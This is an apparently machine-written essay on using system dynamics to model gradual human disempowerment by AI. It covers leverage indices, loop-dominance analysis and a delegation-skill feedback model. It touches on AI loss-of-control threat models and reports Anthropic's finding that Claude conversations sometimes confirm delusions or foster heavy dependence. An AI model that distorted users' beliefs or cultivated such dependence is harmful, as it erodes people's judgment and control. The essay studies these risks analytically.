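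Household spending as a share of output includes what business owners spend. If owners bought more as workers bought less, the share could stay the same while most people lost their leverage as customers. The modeller would need to measure separately the spending of households that live mainly on wages.

The coercive part has the weakest data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could lose control of military systems too subtly for anyone to notice in time, and that the field still needs a formal definition. The number of people who must cooperate before a government can use force against a crowd would be a better measure than the number of soldiers. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. Armed drones could remove that obstacle without shrinking the army.

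A scale from 0 to 1 also can't show the state's leverage over citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state gains economic leverage over people if they come to live on its payments. A score of zero for the tax part wouldn't distinguish citizens who are independent of the state from citizens who rely on it for food, so the model needs a separate variable for their dependence.

### Why the combining rule matters

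Suppose that labour leverage is 0.4, tax leverage 0.5 and electoral leverage 0.9. The total depends on how the modeller combines them:

| Rule | Total | Causal claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.18 | Each kind works only in proportion to the others |
| Minimum | 0.4 | The weakest kind sets the limit |
| Mean | 0.6 | One kind can make up for the loss of another |
| "Or" rule | 0.97 | Any one kind can be enough |

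The "or" rule, one of four that Hayward and colleagues consider, is easiest to understand if the scores are probabilities. For example, withholding work might have a 0.4 probability of forcing a government to back down, withholding taxes 0.5, and withholding votes 0.9. If these are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.97.

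Much of the argument about gradual disempowerment is over this rule. Critics who say people can always vote for regulation are close to the "or" rule. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that votes have less influence once the state stops needing workers, which is closer to the product. Two modellers who agree on every score but use different rules could disagree about whether people have nearly all their leverage or hardly any.

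The rule for combining leverage scores also affects which kind of leverage to protect. Raising labour leverage from 0.4 to 0.5 and raising electoral leverage from 0.9 to 1 increase the mean by the same amount. The first change raises the product by 25% and the second by 11%, and only the first raises the minimum.

Multiplying also makes people seem to lose leverage when the modeller merely splits it into more parts. Five parts at 0.8 have a mean of 0.8 but a product of only 0.33. The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, which rates electoral democracy from 0 to 1, averages the mean of its components with their product, which would give 0.56 in this example. This is a compromise between the causal claims behind the mean and the product, and it would be right only if the truth lay about halfway between them.

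Norway's voters seem to have kept their influence despite large oil revenues, which favours the mean or the "or" rule over the product. This is weak evidence because their labour leverage was never near zero.

### Measuring what an institution can do by itself

An organization can measure its competence by switching its AI off for a day. Suppose an office got 45 cases right a day before it had AI, gets 95 right with AI, and gets 34 right when the AI is off. Without AI it keeps 36% of its present output (34/95), which shows how much work it could still do if the AI failed. It also keeps 76% of its old output (34/45), which shows how much of its earlier ability remains. If a better AI raises the daily total to 190, the first figure drops to 18% although the staff are as good as before, while the second stays at 76%.

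The share of staff who can check the AI's work also has to be measured with a test, because job titles don't show it. The test should mix correct outputs with planted errors, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. The amount of work these staff can check matters too. If five of an office's 20 employees pass and each can check 30 outputs a day, together they can check 150. If the AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, that is only 15% of its work, even though 25% of the staff are competent.

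The share of spending that goes to contractors is easy to measure but hard to interpret as a sign of dependence. AccComp depended on its old vendor, but consultants later helped rescue the firm. A more useful measure is how long the organization could keep working if its main supplier withdrew. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of large organizations' use of language models through direct software connections. Firms that share a supplier can fail at the same time, and a consultant who relies on the same model would be little help.

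The World Bank's government effectiveness index is the best-known measure of competence for whole governments. It combines surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service and policy. Because it measures what people think of a government, it could rise as AI improved services even while officials lost the ability to run them. The margins of error are often wider than a country's change from one year to the next. In editions up to 2024, the Bank also set the world average to zero every year, so the index would not show a decline in competence shared equally by all governments.

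### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest attempt to measure disempowerment in practice. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and rated each of the others as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The table gives rates from Anthropic's summary.

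| Kind | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers use the word "potential" because a conversation rarely shows what the user did afterwards or really values. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and of people acting against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. The true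 rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may never tell the AI.

These rates are per conversation, not per person. If severe reality distortion were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one such case. If a few heavy users account for most cases, far fewer people are affected. The study did not follow users across conversations, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

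The trend comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

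Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but those who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. In a loop diagram, regret can act as a brake when people recognize a mistake, but user ratings don't provide that signal when people have come to believe something false.

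The ratings are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test because there are only four levels. If each level were equally common, rating every conversation "mild" would pass 75% of the time. The study also covers only one company's product and doesn't compare it with advice from friends or horoscopes.

More importantly for these models, it doesn't measure leverage or skill. By its definition, someone who sees her situation accurately and acts on her own values isn't disempowered, even if she has no job, vote or money. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on her values. The researchers give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A modeller could use the rates to study how people come to hand over personal judgments, but not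 as a score for human leverage.

### Other proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts would currently count an AI system's earnings as its owner's income, so they can't show whether the owner or the AI decides how to spend the money. They also suggest tracking how much AI spends without supervision, how much popular content people create, and how complex laws are, as a sign of whether citizens can understand them. Legal complexity is a doubtful measure, since tax codes were too complex for most people to understand long before AI.

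Two proposals show how easily an index can measure something other than human leverage. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) starts from income per person, corrected for inequality and inflation, which measures welfare. A country could score well on it while its citizens had no say in government. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) comes closer by proposing that AI systems measure people's power to achieve their goals and try to increase it. But it does not examine people's ability to influence other people, which votes and strikes depend on.

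*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes influence as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Challenges are fairly easy to count, since a government could publish how many automated decisions people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. A low success rate could mean that the decisions were good or that the appeals process didn't work, so independent reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of the rejected appeals.

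Kulveit and colleagues' most direct suggestion is to track the share of major company decisions that AI makes. This share would be easy to misreport, because a manager who signs everything the AI recommends still officially makes every decision. Firms could record how often managers change a recommendation and whether their changes improve the result.

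## What a diagram shows by itself and what needs a simulation

A modeller who can't measure leverage or competence may decide to stop at a causal loop diagram. Geoff Coyle, a British system dynamicist, thought this was often wise. *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (Coyle, 1999) gives the example of a hospital that treated elderly patients with mild psychiatric illness. Patients stayed briefly, went home and often came back when they got worse. Coyle drew this loop after talking to a senior doctor. It ran through the work of hospital doctors, family doctors and administrators, who each dealt with only part of it.

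The hospital doctors did not know how many people needed a bed because there were two waiting lists, the official one and one in the heads of family doctors, who knew which patients would soon need treatment. Coyle suggested that a committee meet every quarter to review both lists and adjust how long patients stayed, and it was clear without any equations that this might help.

Diagrams of disempowerment can be useful in the same way. The public-finance loop runs from wages through taxes to schools, which different ministries usually handle. Drawing an argument also exposes its assumptions. For example, one doubtful assumption in the accounting-firm map is that a heavier burden makes accountants more careful.

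A diagram can narrow a disagreement to a few arrows. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that competition pushes firms to delegate, but they disagree about whether the owners would lose control of the profits. A diagram can also show what to measure next, which in the translator's loop is the arrow from lost skill to more delegation.

### One diagram, two outcomes

Suppose an office delegates more than usual for a while. Let d be the extra delegation, in percentage points, and s the skill shortfall, in points on a 100-point test. Left alone, each fades at a rate of 0.3 a year, as managers return to old habits and staff get back into practice. But each also feeds the other at a rate c:

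d' = cs − 0.3d

s' = cd − 0.3s

In the diagram, the arrows from delegation to skill shortfall and back both have plus signs, so they form a reinforcing loop. Each variable also has a small balancing loop because it fades, and neither the signs nor the loops depend on c.

Adding the equations shows that the sum of d and s changes at a rate of c − 0.3. If c is 0.2, the growth rate is −0.1 and the disturbance dies out. If c is 0.4, the rate is +0.1 and it grows. Here is what happens to 10 points of extra delegation when there is no skill shortfall at first:

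| Year | Extra delegation if c = 0.2 | Extra delegation if c = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 36.9 |

After a year the two offices look almost the same. Even in the second, extra delegation falls for about 2.4 years before it starts to rise, because the skill shortfall takes time to build. A manager who checked after one or two years would probably conclude that the problem was going away.

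The two arrows will usually differ in strength. Let q be the effect of delegation on skill shortfall and p the effect of skill shortfall on delegation, and let delegation fade at rate a and skill shortfall at rate b. If extra delegation stays at 1, skill shortfall rises until its inflow, q, equals its fading, bs, which happens at s = q/b. This shortfall then adds pq/b to delegation each year, while fading removes a. Delegation therefore grows if pq/b is larger than a, which is the same as:

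pq > ab

The product of the cross-effects, pq, has to exceed the product of the fading rates, ab. The full solution gives the same condition. The growth rates are the roots of λ² + (a + b)λ + ab − pq = 0, and one of them is positive exactly when pq is larger than ab.

One strong arrow is therefore not enough to make a disturbance grow. If delegation damages skill at a rate of 0.9 but lost skill raises delegation at only 0.05, the product is 0.045, which is below the threshold of 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), so the disturbance dies out. Faster recovery can also stop the growth. If refresher training doubles the rate at which skill shortfall fades, to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.18. The office with c at 0.4 has a product of 0.16, so its extra delegation dies out, though only at about 2% a year in the long run.

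The condition holds only for small disturbances, since delegation can't exceed 100%. A modeller can work it out on paper for two variables, but usually has to run the equations on a computer when there are a dozen variables, several delays and nonlinear relationships. The modeller may also need formal measures to find out which loop dominates.

### When the diagram hides the stocks

Some diagrams mislead even about the direction of change. Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, criticizes labelling arrows S and O, for change in the "same" or "opposite" direction. In a diagram of an epidemic, the arrow from the infection rate to the number of susceptible people gets an O, which literally means that when the infection rate falls, the number of susceptible people rises. But that number keeps falling, because every infection takes someone out of the group.

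Every loop in a complete system dynamics model contains at least one stock, so every loop has at least one arrow like this. Richardson prefers plus and minus signs, because a minus can also mean "subtracts from", and recommends drawing boxes around the stocks or using a full stock-and-flow diagram.

Reading each sign as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened avoids the problem, but Richardson thinks this only hides it, because readers still can't see which variables accumulate. His objection applies to most of the word-and-arrow loops in the debate about AI. Suppose people lose 5 points of leverage one year and 3 the next. A reader who doesn't realize that leverage is a stock might think people are recovering, when they have lost 8 points in total.

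### Can people simulate a diagram in their heads?

Marking the stocks on a diagram helps only if people can work out how those stocks will change. *Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000) tested this by showing graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, then asking them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. Only 36% answered correctly, although the flows followed simple patterns.

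In the department-store experiment by Cronin and colleagues, fewer than half the students could tell when the store was fullest or emptiest. Most had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics, yet 17% thought the graph didn't contain enough information to tell when the store was fullest, and 25% thought the same about when it was emptiest. Another 30% thought the store was emptiest in the minute when people were leaving fastest, although more people kept leaving than arriving until the end.

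The answer to the last question depends on which of two areas between the curves is larger. Cronin and colleagues asked 12 members of the university's support staff which area was larger, and all of them got it right. So the students probably had trouble seeing how the areas related to the number of people in the store.

These experiments didn't use causal loop diagrams, so they don't show how often people misread one. But the students had exact figures for one stock with one inflow and one outflow, while someone looking at a map of disempowerment has no figures and has to follow feedback among many stocks. A computer simulation can at least add up the flows correctly.

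### Coyle against Homer and Oliva

Coyle accepted that people can't reliably infer how a complex system will behave from its diagram. In the 1999 lecture and a paper the next year, he asked whether a simulation full of guesses does any better. He feared it could produce what another modeller had called "plausible nonsense".

One of his examples is a 1977 model of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilization. In the theory behind it, rulers who feel their prestige slipping order more monuments. This takes workers away from farming, food runs short, and the rulers respond by ordering even more monuments. Coyle thinks the diagram was useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse. To run the model, however, its builders needed numbers. They assumed, for instance, that the elite averaged its monument building over 75 years, for which Coyle saw no evidence. In the simulation,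 about three million Maya die within ten years and practically nobody is left by 820, even though millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, answer that simulation nearly always adds value. Even when the data are too poor for a firm conclusion, a model can show which information would make one possible. The Maya case arguably supports them. The theory looked good as a diagram but gave an absurd result when simulated, which is a reason to suspect that it leaves something out, perhaps that hungry farmers refused to build monuments or left.

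In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, Coyle (2001) replies that he agrees with them on a lot, but that they still disagree about how much quantification adds to a diagram. Homer recalls in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* that Eric Wolstenholme and others asserted in the early 1980s that one might infer behaviour from maps, but Coyle, who worked with Wolstenholme, denies that they ever claimed this. Clancy and Zaini report that modellers still disagree about whether diagrams without numbers count as system dynamics.

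The office example suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose experts can say only that each cross-effect is between 0.1 and 0.5, and both fading rates are 0.3. Extra delegation might then grow or die out, so a forecast based on one guess would be worth little, as Coyle feared. But the condition also shows that if lost skill raises delegation at a rate below 0.18, the extra delegation dies out for any value of the other effect in that range, because the product of the two effects stays below 0.09, the product of the fading rates. Researchers therefore know what size of effect to look for, which is Homer and Oliva's point.

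Whether a diagram alone can support a policy therefore depends on the policy. Coyle drew one for a large utility company preparing for the year-2000 computer bug. The diagram suggested that unless the company could be sure of fixing every fault, it should protect its ability to carry out its contingency plans, since the money spent on writing them would otherwise be wasted. That advice doesn't depend on the strength of any arrow. Testing staff without AI is a similar case, because it is cheap and useful whether or not the loop is strong enough to run away. But whether one training day a month is enough to stop a decline depends entirely on the strengths of the arrows, so it can't be determined from a diagram alone.

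### Between a map and a full model

A fuzzy cognitive map is a causal loop diagram with a number on each arrow, usually between −1 and 1. The modeller gives each variable a starting value, adds up the weighted effects on it, and uses the result to set its value at the next step. Repeating this shows whether the values settle or cycle.

Here is an invented example in which both variables are simply on or off. A firm delegates unless it noticed errors in the previous step, and it notices errors one step after it delegates:

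| Step | Delegation | Errors noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | On | Off |
| 2 | On | On |
| 3 | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | Off |
| 5 | On | Off |

Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the firm repeats this pattern forever. Mathematicians call this a limit cycle. The cycle would be hard to see in the diagram, which has just one arrow in each direction.

Language models can now draw these maps from text. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), the AI picks out the variables, checks every ordered pair for a causal link (20 pairs for five variables) and bases the weights on the wording. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) applies a similar method to a paragraph about online misinformation and AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found five variables and six links, while a person found four variables and five links in the same text. The resulting map had a limit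 cycle that did not appear in the article, though the article's causal claims implied one.

Such a cycle can be a useful hint, but a writer's choice of a strong verb doesn't show that the effect is strong. The steps also have no fixed length, so the firm in the example might complete the cycle once a month or once a decade. In the simplest version, each value depends only on the previous step's inputs, so nothing accumulates, which is a serious drawback for a variable like skill.

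Another option is to write two or three equations for only the most important loop in the map, as in the office example. This leaves out most of the map, but other people can check every assumption, and the modeller can run the equations over the whole range of plausible strengths.

### How well does AI draw the diagrams?

The easiest test for an AI is to turn plain sentences into arrows. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* used made-up nouns in these sentences so that the AI could not rely on what it already knew. The 11 language models it tested in early 2025 passed 50% of these tests on average, though OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5 passed all of them. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 of the 24 tests because it gave links worded as "the less X, the fewer Y" the wrong sign, and one such error is enough to turn a reinforcing loop into a balancing one.

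The AI models also had to explain the American Revolution and road rage while following instructions about the number of variables and loops. Of their 66 failures, 40 were diagrams with too few feedback loops. Like people, the AI models tended to trace causes to effects without showing how the effects act back on the causes.

Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, added harder tests and tried seven newer models from Google and Anthropic.

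| Task | Number of tests | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn sentences into a diagram | 24 | 83–100% |
| Add links to an existing diagram | 8 | 63–100% |
| Follow instructions about variables and loops | 18 | 67–89% |
| Include the causes that experts consider essential | 3 | 0–33% |
| Find and explain errors in a stock-and-flow model | 7 | 71–100% |
| Fix such errors while building a model | 7 | 0–43% |

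The fourth task is closest to what a modeller of disempowerment needs. No AI model passed more than one of its three tests, though so few tests give only a rough indication. The gap between the last two tasks is easier to use, and Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest having one AI tool criticize a model and pass the criticism to the tool that builds it. Developers have since released stronger AI models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

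*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* used the same 53 diagram tests, so it isn't independent evidence, but it describes the errors in more detail. When language models running on a local computer had to extend a diagram, they often dropped existing links and invented new ones to close a loop. The best cloud models passed all eight of these tests. Invented links are especially damaging in this field because so many conclusions depend on whether a chain of harm closes into a loop.

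AI can also choose the wrong loop pattern for a story. Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, gave GPT-4o three textbook stories, each based on a standard pattern. It recognized two of the patterns every time. It often mistook the third, in which growth runs into a limit, for one in which a firm invests too little to keep growing, but got it right when the prompt included definitions of the patterns. The mistake could have misled someone deciding whether to remove a limit or invest more.

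However, people are not a very high standard to compare AI with. *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra* (Reinholtz, 2025) compared how well ChatGPT o3 and 43 graduate students drew a diagram of groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts. The AI did better than the students and matched the instructor's benchmark, in under 15 minutes per run. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the class average on both the midterm and the final. They were good at identifying stocks and flows and at writing equations, but weaker at drawing graphs of how a system changes over time.

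*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* warns that if diagrams become easy to make, even more people may stop there and never run a simulation. But AI also makes equations easier to write, so more people might run simulations instead. Reinholtz's system turns a diagram into a running model within minutes, then adjusts its loops and numbers until the output matches a pattern of behaviour that the same AI took from written sources. This match is weak evidence, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any curve, and the AI also chose the curve. The result could easily be the plausible nonsense that Coyle worried about, produced much faster. A user could guard against this by asking for 50 versions with different link strengths instead of one. For the office with cross-effects between 0.1 and 0.5, some versions would show extra delegation dying out and others would show it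 growing.

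## Finding when a reinforcing loop takes over

When a simulation shows extra delegation growing year after year, the modeller still has to work out which loop is responsible, and even experienced modellers guess wrong. Sterman's model of the long wave, an economic cycle that lasts for decades, included a reinforcing loop of hoarding, in which slow deliveries lead firms to order more, which slows deliveries further. Kampmann and Oliva report in *Analytical methods for structural dominance analysis in system dynamics* that a later calculation found this loop's effect negligible, although modellers had thought it did much to amplify the cycle.

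A loop or set of loops is dominant when it accounts for most of a model's behaviour in a given period. A reinforcing loop can be in a model from the start but become dominant only years later.

### Why dominance can shift while the diagram stays the same

The signs in a diagram are fixed, but the strength of an effect often depends on how full the stocks are. In *Improving Loops that Matter*, Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein use a population of animals, P, as an example. It starts at 100 and changes each month by births minus deaths:

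births = 0.05P

deaths = 0.02P × e^(5(P/500 − 1))

Births form a reinforcing loop because more animals have more young. Deaths form two balancing loops. A larger population has more deaths even at a constant death rate, and crowding also raises the death rate. The table shows the effect of one additional animal at different population sizes.

| Population | Extra births a month | Extra deaths a month |
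| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| 426 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Up to about 426 animals, each new animal speeds up population growth. Beyond that, the balancing loops take over and each new animal slows growth, even though the arrows in the diagram are the same. The population keeps rising long after the shift and levels off at around 590. Someone who watched only the number of animals would see no sign of the shift except that growth had stopped accelerating.

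### Switching a loop off

The most direct test is to disable a loop and run the model again. David Ford (1999), in *A Behavioral Approach to Feedback Loop Dominance Analysis*, turned this common practice into a procedure. The modeller picks one variable and a period in which it follows a single pattern, which can be linear (changing at a constant speed), exponential (faster and faster) or logarithmic (more and more slowly). The modeller then disables one loop, for instance by holding one of its variables constant. If the pattern changes, the loop was dominant in that period.

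Ford's example is a building project in which 10% of the tasks are available at the start and each finished task makes another one available, as when builders finish one floor and can start the next. Work proceeds at a steady pace until day 27, then slows until day 40. The model has a reinforcing loop, in which finished work releases more work, and a balancing loop, in which the crew slows as it runs out of tasks. Work slows from the first day if the reinforcing loop is removed, and speeds up during the first week if the balancing loop is removed. So both loops are dominant in the first week, when together they produce the steady pace. The reinforcing loop is then dominant alone until day 27, and the balancing loop after that.

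Ford acknowledges that different ways of disabling the same loop may give different results. *The Ford Method* therefore proposes trying a range of constant values instead of one. The choice of value matters for the woman in Huang and Vishnoi's model who starts with a skill of 0.4. Her skill rises if the modeller holds her delegation at 30% and falls if the modeller holds it anywhere above 43%. Both changes slow down over time, so Ford's procedure puts the rise and the fall in the same category.

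### Scoring links and loops

Pathway methods leave every loop switched on and trace each change back along the arrows. One of them, Loops That Matter, comes from Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, and the modelling software Stella now includes it. It starts by giving every arrow a link score at each moment of the simulation. For an arrow from x to z:

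link score = |change in z due to x alone ÷ total change in z| × sign of the link

Suppose z = 2x + y. If x goes from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, z rises by 5, from 14 to 19. The change in x alone would have raised z by 4, so the link from x has a score of 4/5, or 0.8, and the link from y has a score of 1/5, or 0.2.

The loop score is the product of the link scores around the loop. An inactive link has a score of zero, which makes the loop score zero too. The modeller divides each loop score by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores to get a percentage. A loop or set of loops is dominant if it explains at least 50% of the change in all the stocks over the chosen period.

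The first version had a flaw in how it scored the link from a flow to a stock, which could give mathematically identical models different scores. Suppose a stock's inflow rises from 5 to 10 while its outflow rises from 4 to 5. The original formula divided the outflow by the net flow, 5/5, which gave the outflow a score of 1 in magnitude. If a modeller instead combines the two flows into one net flow, that net flow rises from 1 to 5. The outflow's change of 1 is a quarter of the net flow's change of 4, so its score is 0.25. Schoenberg and colleagues corrected the formula in 2021 by dividing the change in each flow by the change in the net flow, which gives the outflow a score of 0.25 in both models.

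With the corrected scores, births dominate the animal population until month 29. For the next two and a half months, the two balancing loops outweigh births only when combined. After about month 31.5, crowding alone accounts for more than half of the change.

Finding the loops can be harder than scoring them. In *Finding the Loops that Matter*, Eberlein and Schoenberg (2020) report that Forrester's model of a city has 43,722,744 loops. Analysts used to keep only a set of short loops that together cover every arrow, but this can leave out the loop that matters most. Eberlein and Schoenberg give the example of an arms race between three countries. A wants as many weapons as B and 90% as many as C. B wants as many as A and 110% as many as C. C wants 110% as many as A and 90% as many as B. No pair can sustain an arms race alone, because the product of the two targets is never above 1. But around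 the loop from A to C to B and back to A, the product is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 1.21, so all three keep arming. By about time 50, the loops through all three countries dominate the model.

The same could happen in a map of gradual disempowerment. An analyst who checks only the loops between pairs of groups (firms and voters, voters and governments, governments and firms) might find each one harmless and miss a dangerous loop that runs through all three groups.

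### Delegation and skill near the tipping point

Eigenvalue analysis measures how fast a small disturbance grows or shrinks. The modeller takes one point in the simulation, replaces the model's curves with straight lines that fit well near that point, and calculates the simplified model's growth rates, or eigenvalues. A positive growth rate means some disturbance grows. The elasticity of a growth rate is the percentage by which it changes when a link or loop becomes 1% stronger.

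In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the natural place to do this is the saddle point between the high-skill and low-skill outcomes. With an AI skill of 0.5, an adaptation speed of 3 and a decay of 2, it lies at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third. Let u be a small deviation in skill from that point and v a small deviation in delegation. Then:

u' = −(1/3)u − (3/8)v

v' = −(2/3)u + 0v

The four coefficients form a table called the Jacobian matrix, [[−1/3, −3/8], [−2/3, 0]]. In words, with both variables in percentage points:

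- If skill is one point too high, it falls back by a third of a point per unit of time, because people learn less as they approach perfection and have more to forget.
- One extra point of delegation lowers skill by three eighths of a point per unit of time.
- One extra point of skill lowers delegation by two thirds of a point per unit of time.
- Extra delegation does nothing to correct itself. It stays until skill changes.

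The loop gain is the product of the two links between skill and delegation, (−3/8) × (−2/3) = 0.25. It is positive, so the loop is reinforcing. The growth rates, λ, are the solutions of

λ² + λ/3 − 0.25 = 0

which are about 0.36 and −0.69. The negative one belongs to people exactly on the boundary between the two basins, who drift towards the saddle. The positive one belongs to everyone else nearby. Their distance from the boundary doubles every ln 2/0.36, or about 1.9, units of time. If skill did not correct itself, the loop alone would produce a growth rate of √0.25 = 0.5, so the self-correction slows the runaway but can't stop it.

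Even when a deviation doubles every 1.9 units of time, a tiny one takes a long time to become visible. Someone who starts a tenth of a point off balance needs about 13 units of time to be ten points off. During most of that period, her skill and habits would look stable.

Cutting either link in the loop changes the growth rates to −1/3 and 0, so no disturbance grows. Because one rate is zero, extra delegation still does lasting harm. If someone's delegation no longer responds to her skill and she delegates one point more, she practices less and her skill settles about 1.1 points lower.

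The elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the loop gain is 0.25/(0.36 × 1.054), or about 0.66, where 1.054 is the difference between the two growth rates. Weakening the loop by 1% therefore slows the runaway by about 0.66%. This ratio holds only for small changes. Halving the loop gain lowers the growth rate by 38%, from 0.36 to 0.22, and raises the doubling time from 1.9 to 3.1.

### When forgetting overtakes learning

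The saddle is a single point, and most people never come near it. The woman who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her work passes it at some distance. In the table, learning is the term that raises her skill, forgetting is the term that lowers it, and loss measures how far work falls short of perfect.

| Time | Learning | Forgetting | Loss with AI | Loss if she did all the work herself that day | Loss if she had never used AI |
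| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.300 | 0.328 | 0.219 |
| 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.294 | 0.322 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.311 | 0.427 | 0.04 |

Forgetting overtakes learning at about time 1.7. Her work with AI is then the best it has been so far and better than what she could do alone, and it keeps improving until about time 2, even as her skill falls. If a manager tested the AI by asking her to work without it for a day, her loss would rise from 0.294 to 0.322, and the manager would conclude that the AI was helping. But her loss would be only 0.156 if she had never used AI.

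Even the later warning is weak, because her loss rises only from 0.293 to 0.311 between time 2 and time 5, then falls again as the AI takes over nearly everything.

By Ford's test, the reinforcing loop takes over at time 1.7. With delegation held at 30%, her skill would rise more and more slowly. With the loop active, it also rises more and more slowly until time 1.7, but then falls faster and faster, so the pattern differs only from then on.

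An older pathway method, the pathway participation metric, dates the loop's dominance earlier, to the first day. It measures how much each cause contributes to one stock's speeding up or slowing down. At the start, rising delegation accounts for two thirds of the slowdown in her learning, and her approach to a ceiling accounts for the other third.

If we count each stock's effect on itself as a single loop, Loops That Matter gives the loop between delegation and skill 56% of the total score at the start and 72% at time 2.5, but zero at the moment when her skill peaks. Skill is not changing at that moment, so every loop that passes through it scores zero. Schoenberg and colleagues chose this property deliberately, to measure which loops are changing the stocks. But anyone who looked at the scores only at the turning point would wrongly conclude that the loop played no part in the turn.

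I would put most weight on Ford's answer here, if the question is when skill starts to decline because of the loop.

The pathway metric is more useful for acting before skill declines, because it shows the downward pressure while skill is still rising.

### Which link to weaken

The loop gain depends only on the product of the two link strengths, so the growth rate is equally sensitive to both. Halving how strongly delegation responds to skill slows the runaway growth as much as halving how strongly skill responds to delegation. But real measures rarely change only one coefficient. The table compares two measures for the woman in the example.

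| Change | Growth rate at the saddle | Delegation she can safely start with | Her long-run skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.36 | 24% | None |
| Delegation adapts half as fast | 0.22 | 27% | None |
| Forgetting is half as strong | 0.33 | 37% | Full |

Slower adaptation changes the growth rate more, but the loop still takes over because she starts at 30% and the boundary moves only to 27%. Weaker forgetting hardly changes the growth rate, but it moves the saddle from one third delegation to one half, which raises the boundary too. A modeller who ranked the two measures by growth rate alone would recommend slower adaptation, even though only weaker forgetting stops the loop from taking over.

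Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, weaker forgetting raises the boundary at every level of skill. Slower adaptation raises it for people who are worse than the AI but can lower it for people who are better, because they then take longer to stop using a tool that does worse work than they do. These results support measures such as refresher exercises over rules that only slow the adoption of AI.

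A firm could also give delegation the self-correction it lacks. Suppose it keeps pulling delegation back towards one third, at a rate d. The runaway stops when d/3 is at least as large as the loop gain of 0.25, so d has to be at least 0.75. The firm would then have to remove half of any excess within about 0.9 units of time. Nobody has measured how long a unit of time is, so a yearly review might be far too slow or quite fast enough.

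### How far to trust the results

In a model with one stock, the methods largely agree. Hayward and Roach tested several in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, using a simple epidemic model in which nobody recovers. All of them placed the shift from the reinforcing to the balancing loop when the number of infected people is growing fastest. When Hayward and Roach added recovery, which makes a second stock matter, the methods gave different times for the shift and sometimes identified different loops as dominant.

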